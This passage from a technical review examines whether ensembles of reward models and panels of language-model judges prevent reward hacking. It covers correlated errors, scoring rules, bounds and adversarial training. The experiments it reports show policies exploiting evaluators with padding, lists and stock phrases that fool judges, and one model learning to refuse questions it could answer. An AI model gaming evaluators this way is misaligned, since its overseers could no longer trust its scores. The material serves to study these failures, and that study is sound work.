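| Sound and ordinary | 1.0 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
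| Nonsense that fools one member | 0.0 | 6.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 | 1.30 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.05 |
| Excellent but unusual | 2.0 | 3.0, 0.5, 2.5, 0.6, 2.4 | 1.80 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Padded, and fools every member | 0.5 | 2.7, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 2.4 | 2.60 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.46 |

The mean ranks the nonsense above the sound answer because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The other three rules rank the two correctly. But the minimum and the mean minus standard deviation are so cautious that they rank the excellent answer, whose scores vary across members, below the ordinary one. All four rules rank the padded answer first.

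The rules differ in how many members must overrate a response before its score rises. Suppose a fraction f of the members overrate it by D points and the rest score it correctly. The mean rises by fD, so one member's error is enough. The standard deviation is $D\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is larger than fD until f reaches one half, so the mean minus the standard deviation rises only when more than half the members overrate the response. The same is true of the median. The minimum rises only if every member overrates it. With a variance penalty, a small error by a minority of members can still raise the score. For example, with five members and $\lambda$ = 0.5, one member's error raises the score if it is under 2.5 points.

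All of this assumes that the members' scores have a common zero. Bradley–Terry training leaves that zero arbitrary, so one member might add 10 to every score for a prompt while another subtracts 10. The minimum would then always come from the second member, and the ensemble would amount to one reward model. (The mean still ranks the responses to that prompt correctly, since a constant shifts them all equally.) Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small term to the training loss:

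$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2\big]$$

With $\eta$ = 0.01, this pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero without much affecting the gap between them. Members' scores can differ in scale as well as offset, and a member whose scores are twice as spread out has twice the influence on the mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use separate calibration data to put all judges on a common scale, but warn that offsets specific to one prompt can remain.

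### The first test on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and his co-authors, but used ensembles of proxy reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

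The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Within that range, gold reward never fell as n increased when the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean score and the labels were noisy.

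Reinforcement learning optimised harder against the reward models, and without a KL penalty both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse. So the ensemble's main benefit here was to let the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell.

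When the policy trained against the mean of the clean-label proxies, the variance among their scores nearly tripled, which suggests that the policy was finding outputs that only some of the proxies overrated. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5 times when training used the mean, but only about 20% when it used the variance penalty. Ensembles of four or five proxies worked noticeably better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

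These conditions may have made the ensembles look more effective than they would be with human labelling errors. Random label flips do not favour any particular kind of response, but human mistakes often do, because tired or hurried annotators rely on simple cues such as length and politeness. Every model in an ensemble can learn the same cue from those mistakes.

### Varying the pretraining as well

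Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For their third task, writing summaries that stick to the facts of a news article, they trained evaluators on human-labelled examples of whether one text follows from another.

Most ensembles start from one pretrained language model, so their members begin with the same way of representing text. To test more varied models, the researchers also pretrained five from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

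On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest models' accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time if they had different pretraining seeds, and 57% if they shared one. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than half the time at all three sizes, on both the Reddit and the assistant tasks.

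Their results also give a rough idea of how much of a reward model's apparent gain is specific to that model. On the Reddit task, the largest reward models scored their own best-of-64 choices an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining as the one that made the choice scored those summaries 1.96 points higher, and reward models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points higher. About a quarter of the gain therefore disappeared when a reward model with different pretraining did the scoring. Some of the remaining gain may also be error, if all the models make the same mistake.

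When a single large reward model picked from 64 candidate summaries, its choice beat the unoptimised policy's summary on 85.3% of prompts. An ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. At this size, averaging the members' scores did at least as well as the cautious rules, whereas Coste's team had found averaging the weakest rule under noisy labels. Taking the minimum score did slightly better only among small models, and only on some measures, so the choice of rule seems to matter less than how much the members differ.

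The benefit of the extra variety is clearer in reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score that a much larger reward model assigned to policies trained on the assistant task with the smallest reward models. Each policy was trained for a fixed number of steps, chosen so that training roughly converged.

| KL penalty coefficient | Single reward model | Mean of five, different fine-tuning | Mean of five, different pretraining |
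|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, all three do about equally well. The single reward model produces its best policy at a penalty of 0.1, and quality drops as the penalty is lowered further. The ensemble with different pretraining produces a better policy, at a penalty of 0.05, but quality drops at lower penalties there too, so the ensemble delays overoptimisation without removing it.

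With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the policy trained on the varied ensemble was still improving at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01. This result may overstate the improvement, because the judge learned from the same comparisons as the ensemble and may have shared its errors. When the researchers used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge for the largest reward models, they saw more reward hacking.

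### Exploits that every member rewarded

To find out what the remaining exploitation looked like, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained policies' outputs with the preference data. They identified five changes that the ensemble had failed to prevent:

- Assistant policies put about half their answers in list form. In the preference data only about 8% of answers were lists, and people rejected these about as often as they chose them.
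- Reddit summaries doubled in length. People did prefer slightly longer summaries, but the preferred ones were far shorter than these.
- The longest passage that Reddit summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out figures, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to contradict.

The human data contained a mild length preference, which all the members extended well beyond the tested range. The lists are harder to explain, since the data showed no preference for them. Only three of the five members produced list-heavy policies when used alone, but the ensemble's mean produced one too. Taking the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, offers no protection once three of five members share an error. The minimum might have helped if the other two members really did score lists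 lower, but the researchers plotted only the mean.

Ensembles usually signal uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, where small differences between members change whether a response is classed as preferred. They tend to be overconfident far from that boundary. A policy that keeps raising its score moves into that distant region, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction, so that their agreement looks like confidence.

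### What an ensemble costs, and cheaper substitutes

Every member of an ensemble must score every response. Fu and Xue (2026) timed an ensemble of four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each in *UMM-RM*. Training the ensemble took about four hours, compared with one hour for a single model, and scoring a batch took 1,544 milliseconds, compared with 382. Reinforcement learning also has to generate the responses and update the policy, so the whole run needs less than four times the compute. Using members with different pretraining takes far more compute, because a developer must pretrain several language models from scratch.

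The compute used for an ensemble could instead go to one larger reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results allow a rough comparison. On the Reddit task, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining achieved a win rate of 85.0%, and a single 3-billion-parameter model achieved 85.3%. When both options were one size smaller, the ensemble achieved 72.1% and the single model 79.2%. On the assistant task, the ensemble was about a point better in one of these comparisons and about a point worse in the other. Overall, the ensembles did no better than a single larger model with fewer parameters in total. The two approaches can be combined, since ensembles still helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments when the reward models were nearly as big as the policy.

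Averaging the reward models' weights instead of their scores saves compute, because it leaves a single network to run. This works when the models started from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning leaves their weights close enough that the networks in between also perform well. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally produces a useless one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned reward models from one pretrained model with different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints, then averaged them. On the Reddit task, a policy trained against an average of six beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the language model that had labelled the training data.

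Quality still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse longer than averaging six, but the best policy it produced was no better. The researchers suspect that the four extra models were less accurate.

Averaging the weights of several reward models may suppress quirks learned in only a few training runs better than averaging their scores does. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which a feature, such as length, affects the score only if one layer detects it and the next layer uses it. If a fraction $p$ of the runs learn the feature, averaging scores makes its effect proportional to $p$. Averaging weights scales both layers' contributions by $p$, so the effect is proportional to $p^2$. A quirk learned in one run out of five therefore keeps 20% of its influence in an ensemble but only 4% in a weight average. Consistent with this, when the researchers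 flipped a quarter of the training labels, the weight average memorised fewer of the wrong ones than an ensemble did.

A feature learned in every run has p = 1 and keeps all its influence under either weight averaging or an ensemble, so the researchers expect a shared preference for length to survive. Unlike an ensemble, weight averaging produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. It also requires members to share their pretraining, whereas an ensemble can use members with different pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

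In work first posted in December 2025, Fu and Xue build the variety into a single network. They copy each feed-forward layer of a language model eight times. One copy, or "expert", is always active, and a router chooses when to use the other seven. After training this network on preferences, they merge the eight copies into one by taking a weighted average. The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary reward model but takes about twice as long to train.

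During reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaked and then fell, but it stayed well above the level reached with an ordinary reward model. With four or six routed experts active during training, it was also generally higher than with weight averaging or a four-member ensemble. The difference was smaller when a language model judged the responses. The six-expert version beat the mean of the ensemble on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest, while the four-expert version lost more often than it won. The reward models were weak. On one standard test of helpfulness, the ordinary reward model chose the preferred response 44.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, and the best merged one did so 57.6% of the time. It is unclear whether the ranking of methods would hold for reward models good enough to use.

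### Panels of language-model judges

Developers who can't afford to pretrain five models can combine judges from different companies. These differ in architecture and training data as well as seed, so it should be harder for a policy to fool them all at once.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on school mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and rewarded it according to the probability that a judge without access to the right answer would say "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" At first, the policy was its own judge, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued long past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions were by then full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

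The researchers then added three judges from other model families (Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) and averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The policy had found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

The ensemble failed even though this way of averaging is fairly cautious. If three judges give a wrong answer a 99% chance of being right and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. A policy therefore gains much more by raising the lowest score than by raising the others further. In this experiment, showing the judge the correct answer on some of the problems prevented the collapse, which adding three more judges had not done. Doing this for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and doing it for 1% worked almost as well.

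Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. To discourage guessing, the researchers made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

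The strict judges gave low scores to correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, so refusing to answer earned a higher reward than answering correctly. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse 89–98% of the questions about former capitals that it could previously answer, depending on the judge, though it still named nearly all present-day capitals. These questions had not appeared in training, and the model had generalised from a handful of rejected answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for about 95% of the questions it had refused.

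A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, did no better. It eliminated 85% of the known former capitals in one of the two models tested and 95% in the other. Requiring every judge's approval would have rejected even more correct answers, unless the researchers relaxed each judge's threshold. Cautious rules guard against overrating but can make underrating worse. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone, so developers can't count on disagreement to expose such a problem.

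## Errors that every evaluator in an ensemble shares

A *shared error* is the part of the error in a response's score that all members of an ensemble have in common, so averaging over more members does not reduce it.

### How correlation limits averaging

Let $e_j$ be judge j's error on a response, meaning its score minus the true quality, leaving out any constant that the judge adds to every response to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab consider J judges whose errors each average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. The average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so the mean error $\bar e$ has variance

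$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\big) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{(J-1)\rho}{J}\right)$$

With uncorrelated errors, the variance is $\sigma^2/J$ and keeps falling as judges are added. With positive $\rho$, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ and never falls below it, however many judges are added.

The same formula gives an *effective number* of judges, which is how many independent judges would have the same variance:

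$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s, because people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

| Average correlation | 2 judges | 4 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

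At a correlation of 0.5, four judges count as 1.6, and a thousand judges would count as slightly less than two.

### How search uses up the gain

The variance describes errors on typical responses, but an optimiser picks the response with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound the error on the winner of best-of-K sampling, the procedure that earlier sections called best-of-n. On average, the ensemble's score for the winner exceeds its true quality by at most

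$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Here $\bar b$ is the judges' average offset for the prompt and does not affect which candidate wins. The quantity $v$ measures the spread of the mean error and equals $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$ if the errors are normally distributed.

The bound holds when the K candidates come from one fixed distribution, over which the errors average zero, and the errors are *sub-Gaussian*. Sub-Gaussian means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. Formally, $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\bar e}] \le e^{t^2v/2}$ for every number $t$. The candidates need not be independent.

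The proof uses the fact that the winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each error, and the expected value of that sum is at most $K e^{t^2v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error is at most $(\log K)/t + tv/2$ on average. Setting $t = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$ minimizes this expression and gives the bound $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. A similar argument shows that the winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average.

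Suppose one judge has an error variance of 1 and no offset. At K = 32, the bound is 2.63 points. Four such judges with a correlation of 0.5 have $v$ = 1/1.6 = 0.625, which lowers the bound to 2.08. But their bound returns to 2.63 at K = 256, so sampling eight times as many candidates cancels the gain. In general, an ensemble has the same bound at $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates as a single judge has at K. Here $J_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.6, and $32^{1.6}$ is 256. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above $32^2$, or 1,024. With four independent judges, the bound would return to 2.63 at about a million candidates.

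Real overstatement can be much lower than the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it. If quality also follows a normal distribution with variance 1, overstatement with four judges reaches the single judge's K = 32 level at a K of about 420. At that point, the four judges pick better responses than the single judge did at K = 32, because a longer search finds better candidates as well as larger errors. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which ensembles let the policy move further before quality fell.

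The sub-Gaussian assumption is the one most likely to fail. In the earlier example, the overrated responses make up one in 10,000 and score above everything else. If the ensemble overrates them by ten points and scores the rest correctly, the variance of its error is only 0.01, and using that variance for $v$ would give a bound of 0.37 points at K = 1,000. But a search of that size selects an overrated response about 10% of the time, so the average overstatement is nearly one point. The smallest $v$ that satisfies the assumption is about 5.4, more than 500 times the variance. A developer who has measured only variances and correlations therefore can't rely on the bound.

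The result also holds for a search that reacts to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian whatever the search has seen so far. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition because it moves the policy towards responses that the judges overrate, so Afrin and Shihab make no claim about policies and evaluators that change together during training.

### Why the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error

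Suppose five judges all score answers written as lists one point higher than the same content in prose. We can't tell from the scores alone whether lists really are one point better or all five judges overrate them by one point.

Afrin and Shihab's identification result generalises this example. Let $h$ be any function of the response that averages zero over the candidates. If we add $h$ to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the scores stay the same, because each score is quality plus error (plus the prompt's offset). Any statistic computed from the scores also stays the same, but the shared error has changed by $h$. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble or an extra assumption about the errors.

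Disagreement between judges is one such statistic. Split each judge's error into a shared part $c$ and an independent individual part $u_j$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. The shared part appears only in the first formula. Compare two panels of four judges, each judge having an error variance of 1. In one panel the shared part accounts for 0.9 of that variance, and in the other for 0.1. The first panel has a disagreement of 0.075 and a mean-error variance of 0.925. The second has nine times the disagreement, 0.675, but its mean-error variance is only 0.325. The panel that looks more reliable is much easier to exploit.

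Selecting the output with the highest mean score makes shared errors more harmful. If four judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the shared part is half of each judge's error variance but four-fifths of the variance of their mean error. If all the parts are normally distributed, shared error therefore accounts for about 80% of the overstatement in the selected output's score. A rule that penalises disagreement, such as the mean minus the standard deviation, can respond only to errors that differ between judges.

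Logic can supply some of the missing outside information. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of language models contradictory claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. On three datasets of longer texts, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the contradiction check could certify that between 2% and 11% were false. The check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because it can't distinguish those verdicts from correct ones without knowing which claim is true.

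The models' internal activations also contain information that is missing from their verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on both models' activations to identify shared errors among the claims both accepted. The best version ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time on data like its training data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only one model's activations did just as well, so it was probably detecting that model's own mistakes rather than something specific to the pair. Training the classifier also required labelled examples, so the method still depends on an outside check.

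### Why one noisy outside judge is not enough

An auditor can estimate each ensemble member's error by subtracting the score of a stronger judge outside the ensemble from the member's score. But the outside judge makes errors too. If its score is the true quality plus an error $\eta$, this method subtracts $\eta$ from every member's estimated error. If $\eta$ is also independent of the members' errors and has variance $\tau^2$, every estimated variance and covariance rises by $\tau^2$. The auditor then can't distinguish the judge's error from one that the whole ensemble shares using these estimates, and the disagreement between members doesn't change.

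In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but an outside judge with an error variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. If the outside judge has the same bias as the ensemble, subtraction cancels the bias, so the estimate is too low and the ensemble wrongly appears sound.

Two outside judges solve the first problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The auditor estimates the members' errors twice, once against each judge, and takes the covariance between the two sets. Noise that appears in only one set averages out. In the simulation, this method gave 0.623.

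Real judges may not be independent enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation makes it unlikely that both models measure quality well on open-ended prompts. An exact check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, is a much better anchor, but is available for only some tasks.

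Even with an exact check, certifying an ensemble takes a lot of data. The researchers derived a version of their bound that replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with known limits on the scores, and applied it to mathematics problems using 80 pairs of responses. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and search size, the bound was no better than the limit implied by the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

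### An audit on mathematics problems

Afrin and Shihab also measured how much ensembles help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. They took five reward models, three based on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral, and formed all 31 possible panels, from single models to the full five. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 320 problems. They used 200 problems to fit the scoring rules and estimate variances, and kept 120 for the final test. Every panel scored the same candidates, so differences in the answers can't explain differences between panels.

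At K = 32, the full panel chose correctly more often than a single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). With prompt offsets removed, its score overstated quality by 0.107 less (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The reduction in overstatement is clear, but the gain in correct choices might be close to zero.

The plain mean of the five scores selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, and no other rule for combining them was clearly better. Taking the minimum, penalising disagreement, and choosing weights to minimise the estimated variance each got 13. A rule designed to remove shared influences got 11, and the judge that had looked best on the earlier problems got 9. The interval for each difference from the plain mean included zero.

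The test could not have detected modest differences. The generator solved only 3% of items, and only 41% of the 320 problems had a correct answer among their 32 candidates. A stronger generator would have given the judges more correct answers to choose from. The experiment also used only best-of-K, so it doesn't show how the panels would perform under reinforcement learning.

In an earlier audit, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a four-judge panel drawn from the same three families had an effective size of 1.56 with one generator and 1.49 with another. These estimates compared the judges with a single outside reward model. If that model's noise was independent of the panel's errors, it made those errors look more correlated than they were, and the true effective size was higher.

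### How correlated evaluators from different families are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independently language-model judges from different companies err. The nine judges came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tasks involved inference between sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A judge erred when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The fourth task, RewardBench, involved choosing the better of two responses. The last column below gives the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

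| Task | Effective votes | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing a response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which limits any number of similar judges to about 2.6 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and the independent panel. (A developer would need labelled data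 to find out which single judge was best.)

Ambiguous questions don't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Some of the shared errors may still be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since annotators often disagreed.

Using judges from different model families helped very little. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.436 between judges from the same family. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

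The pattern holds across many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Even independent models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But that does not easily explain why two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both erred.

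More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The study compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so direct copying within a company can't explain the trend. Replacing weak judges with strong ones should therefore make the errors smaller, but more of the remaining error should be shared.

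Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model correct on 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tested still showed the preference after the researchers controlled for accuracy. When a policy and its judges are similar, some of the policy's ordinary mistakes may therefore earn a high score before any optimisation.

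Most of these measurements come from right-or-wrong answers to fixed questions. They support the general claim that reward models share errors, but the exact effective numbers may differ for continuous scores or for outputs from a policy under training.

### The policy that a growing ensemble approaches

The variance formula describes scores. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a matching result about the policy that comes out of training. Suppose a developer repeats one training procedure to produce reward models $r_1, \dots, r_n$, each an independent draw from all the reward models that the procedure could produce. Let $R_n$ be their average score, and let $\bar r$ be the average over every possible draw. Let $\pi(r)$ be the policy that exactly maximises reward $r$ minus a fixed KL penalty, and let $r^*$ be the gold reward.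 If all the rewards are bounded, then as n grows

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n)}[r^*] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r)}[r^*]$$

and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times as many reward models halve it.

The proof first shows that the average of n independent draws differs from $\bar r$ by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. It then shows that if two rewards are close on the starting policy's responses, the policies optimised for them earn similar gold rewards. These gold rewards differ by at most a constant times the distance between the two rewards, although the constant can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

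The ensemble therefore approaches the policy aligned with its members' average reward, $\bar r$. This is the gold-aligned policy only if $\bar r$ is unbiased, meaning that it equals $r^*$ on every response, apart from a constant for each prompt. Any other difference between $\bar r$ and $r^*$ is a shared error of the training procedure. New random seeds give new independent draws around $\bar r$, but they don't move $\bar r$. In practice, shared errors would look like the surviving exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found, such as overlong summaries.

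Averaging over an infinitely large ensemble removes all random variation between reward models, but optimising that average can still leave the policy worse than it began. In a small example, a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely at the start: a sound one with true quality 1 and a padded one with true quality 0.5. On average, the reward models score the sound response correctly but give the padded one 1.5. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, optimising the gold reward would raise the share of sound responses from 50% to 73%, and average quality from 0.75 to 0.87. Optimising the infinite ensemble would instead cut the share of sound responses to 27% and average quality to 0.63.

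### What would make the errors more independent

Halving the correlation that Kohli measured, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise nine judges from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5. It isn't obvious how to do this. Eisenstein and colleagues found that varying the pretraining helped, but using judges from different companies seems to add little more. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. A different architecture may not be enough either. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, did not clearly add diversity.

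Training each member on separate data could also help, since chance errors in one set of labels would then affect only one member. Gorbett and colleagues tested a simple version with linear classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a claim is true. Training the two classifiers in a pair on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.043 for one type of classifier and not at all for the other. The share of false claims that both classified as true didn't change. Splitting a dataset also doesn't remove biases found throughout it, such as annotators' preference for longer answers.

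Lower correlation may matter less than better accuracy. If two evaluators wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two evaluators each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err together 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this rate to 8.2%, while leaving the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. With one type of classifier, Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation when the two models came from different families, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

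An evaluator that relies on a different kind of evidence is the most promising source of independence. A program that runs code or compares an answer with a known solution has its own faults, but there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's bias towards confident phrasing. This may be why Rentschler and Roberts gained more from revealing the right answer on 1% of problems than from adding three judges from other model families. People may also differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, though the comparison favours humans because the annotators' own majority defined the right answer.

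Developers can also choose evaluators by measuring how often they make the same errors, instead of relying on model family. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, two models accepted the same false claim between 0.5% and 29% of the time, depending on the pair and dataset. That range is far wider than the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. The measurement needs some trusted labels, and it should use responses from the policy in training, because evaluators that rarely err together on ordinary text may still share errors on the unusual text that optimisation produces.

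## Training a reward model on attacks against it

Adding more evaluators does little about the errors they share. A developer can instead use *adversarial training*, a method borrowed from image classification, to correct one reward model's errors. An attacker finds inputs that the model gets wrong, and the developer adds them to the training data with the right labels and retrains the model. In image classification, an altered picture keeps its original label, but for a reward model someone has to judge whether a high-scoring text is actually bad.

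A retrained reward model can easily pass a replay of the old attacks, because it has just trained on them. An *adaptive attacker*, meaning a new optimiser trained against the retrained model, is a much harder test.

### How Adv-RM finds its training examples

Bukharin and colleagues call their method Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, the target $r_1$ and a second model $r_2$, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each round has four steps.

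1. **Attack.** Reinforcement learning trains a copy of an ordinary language model to write responses that $r_1$ scores high and $r_2$ scores low.
2. **Filter.** The researchers keep a response only if $r_1$ scores it above a threshold and the gap between the two models is far outside its usual range (more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses).
3. **Pair.** Each surviving response becomes the loser in a new comparison. The winner is an ordinary response to the same prompt that $r_1$ scored above average, though still below the attack.
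4. **Retrain.** About 1,000 of these pairs join the original preference data, and a new reward model trains on the whole set from scratch.

The next round attacks the new model. In step 1, the attacker's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

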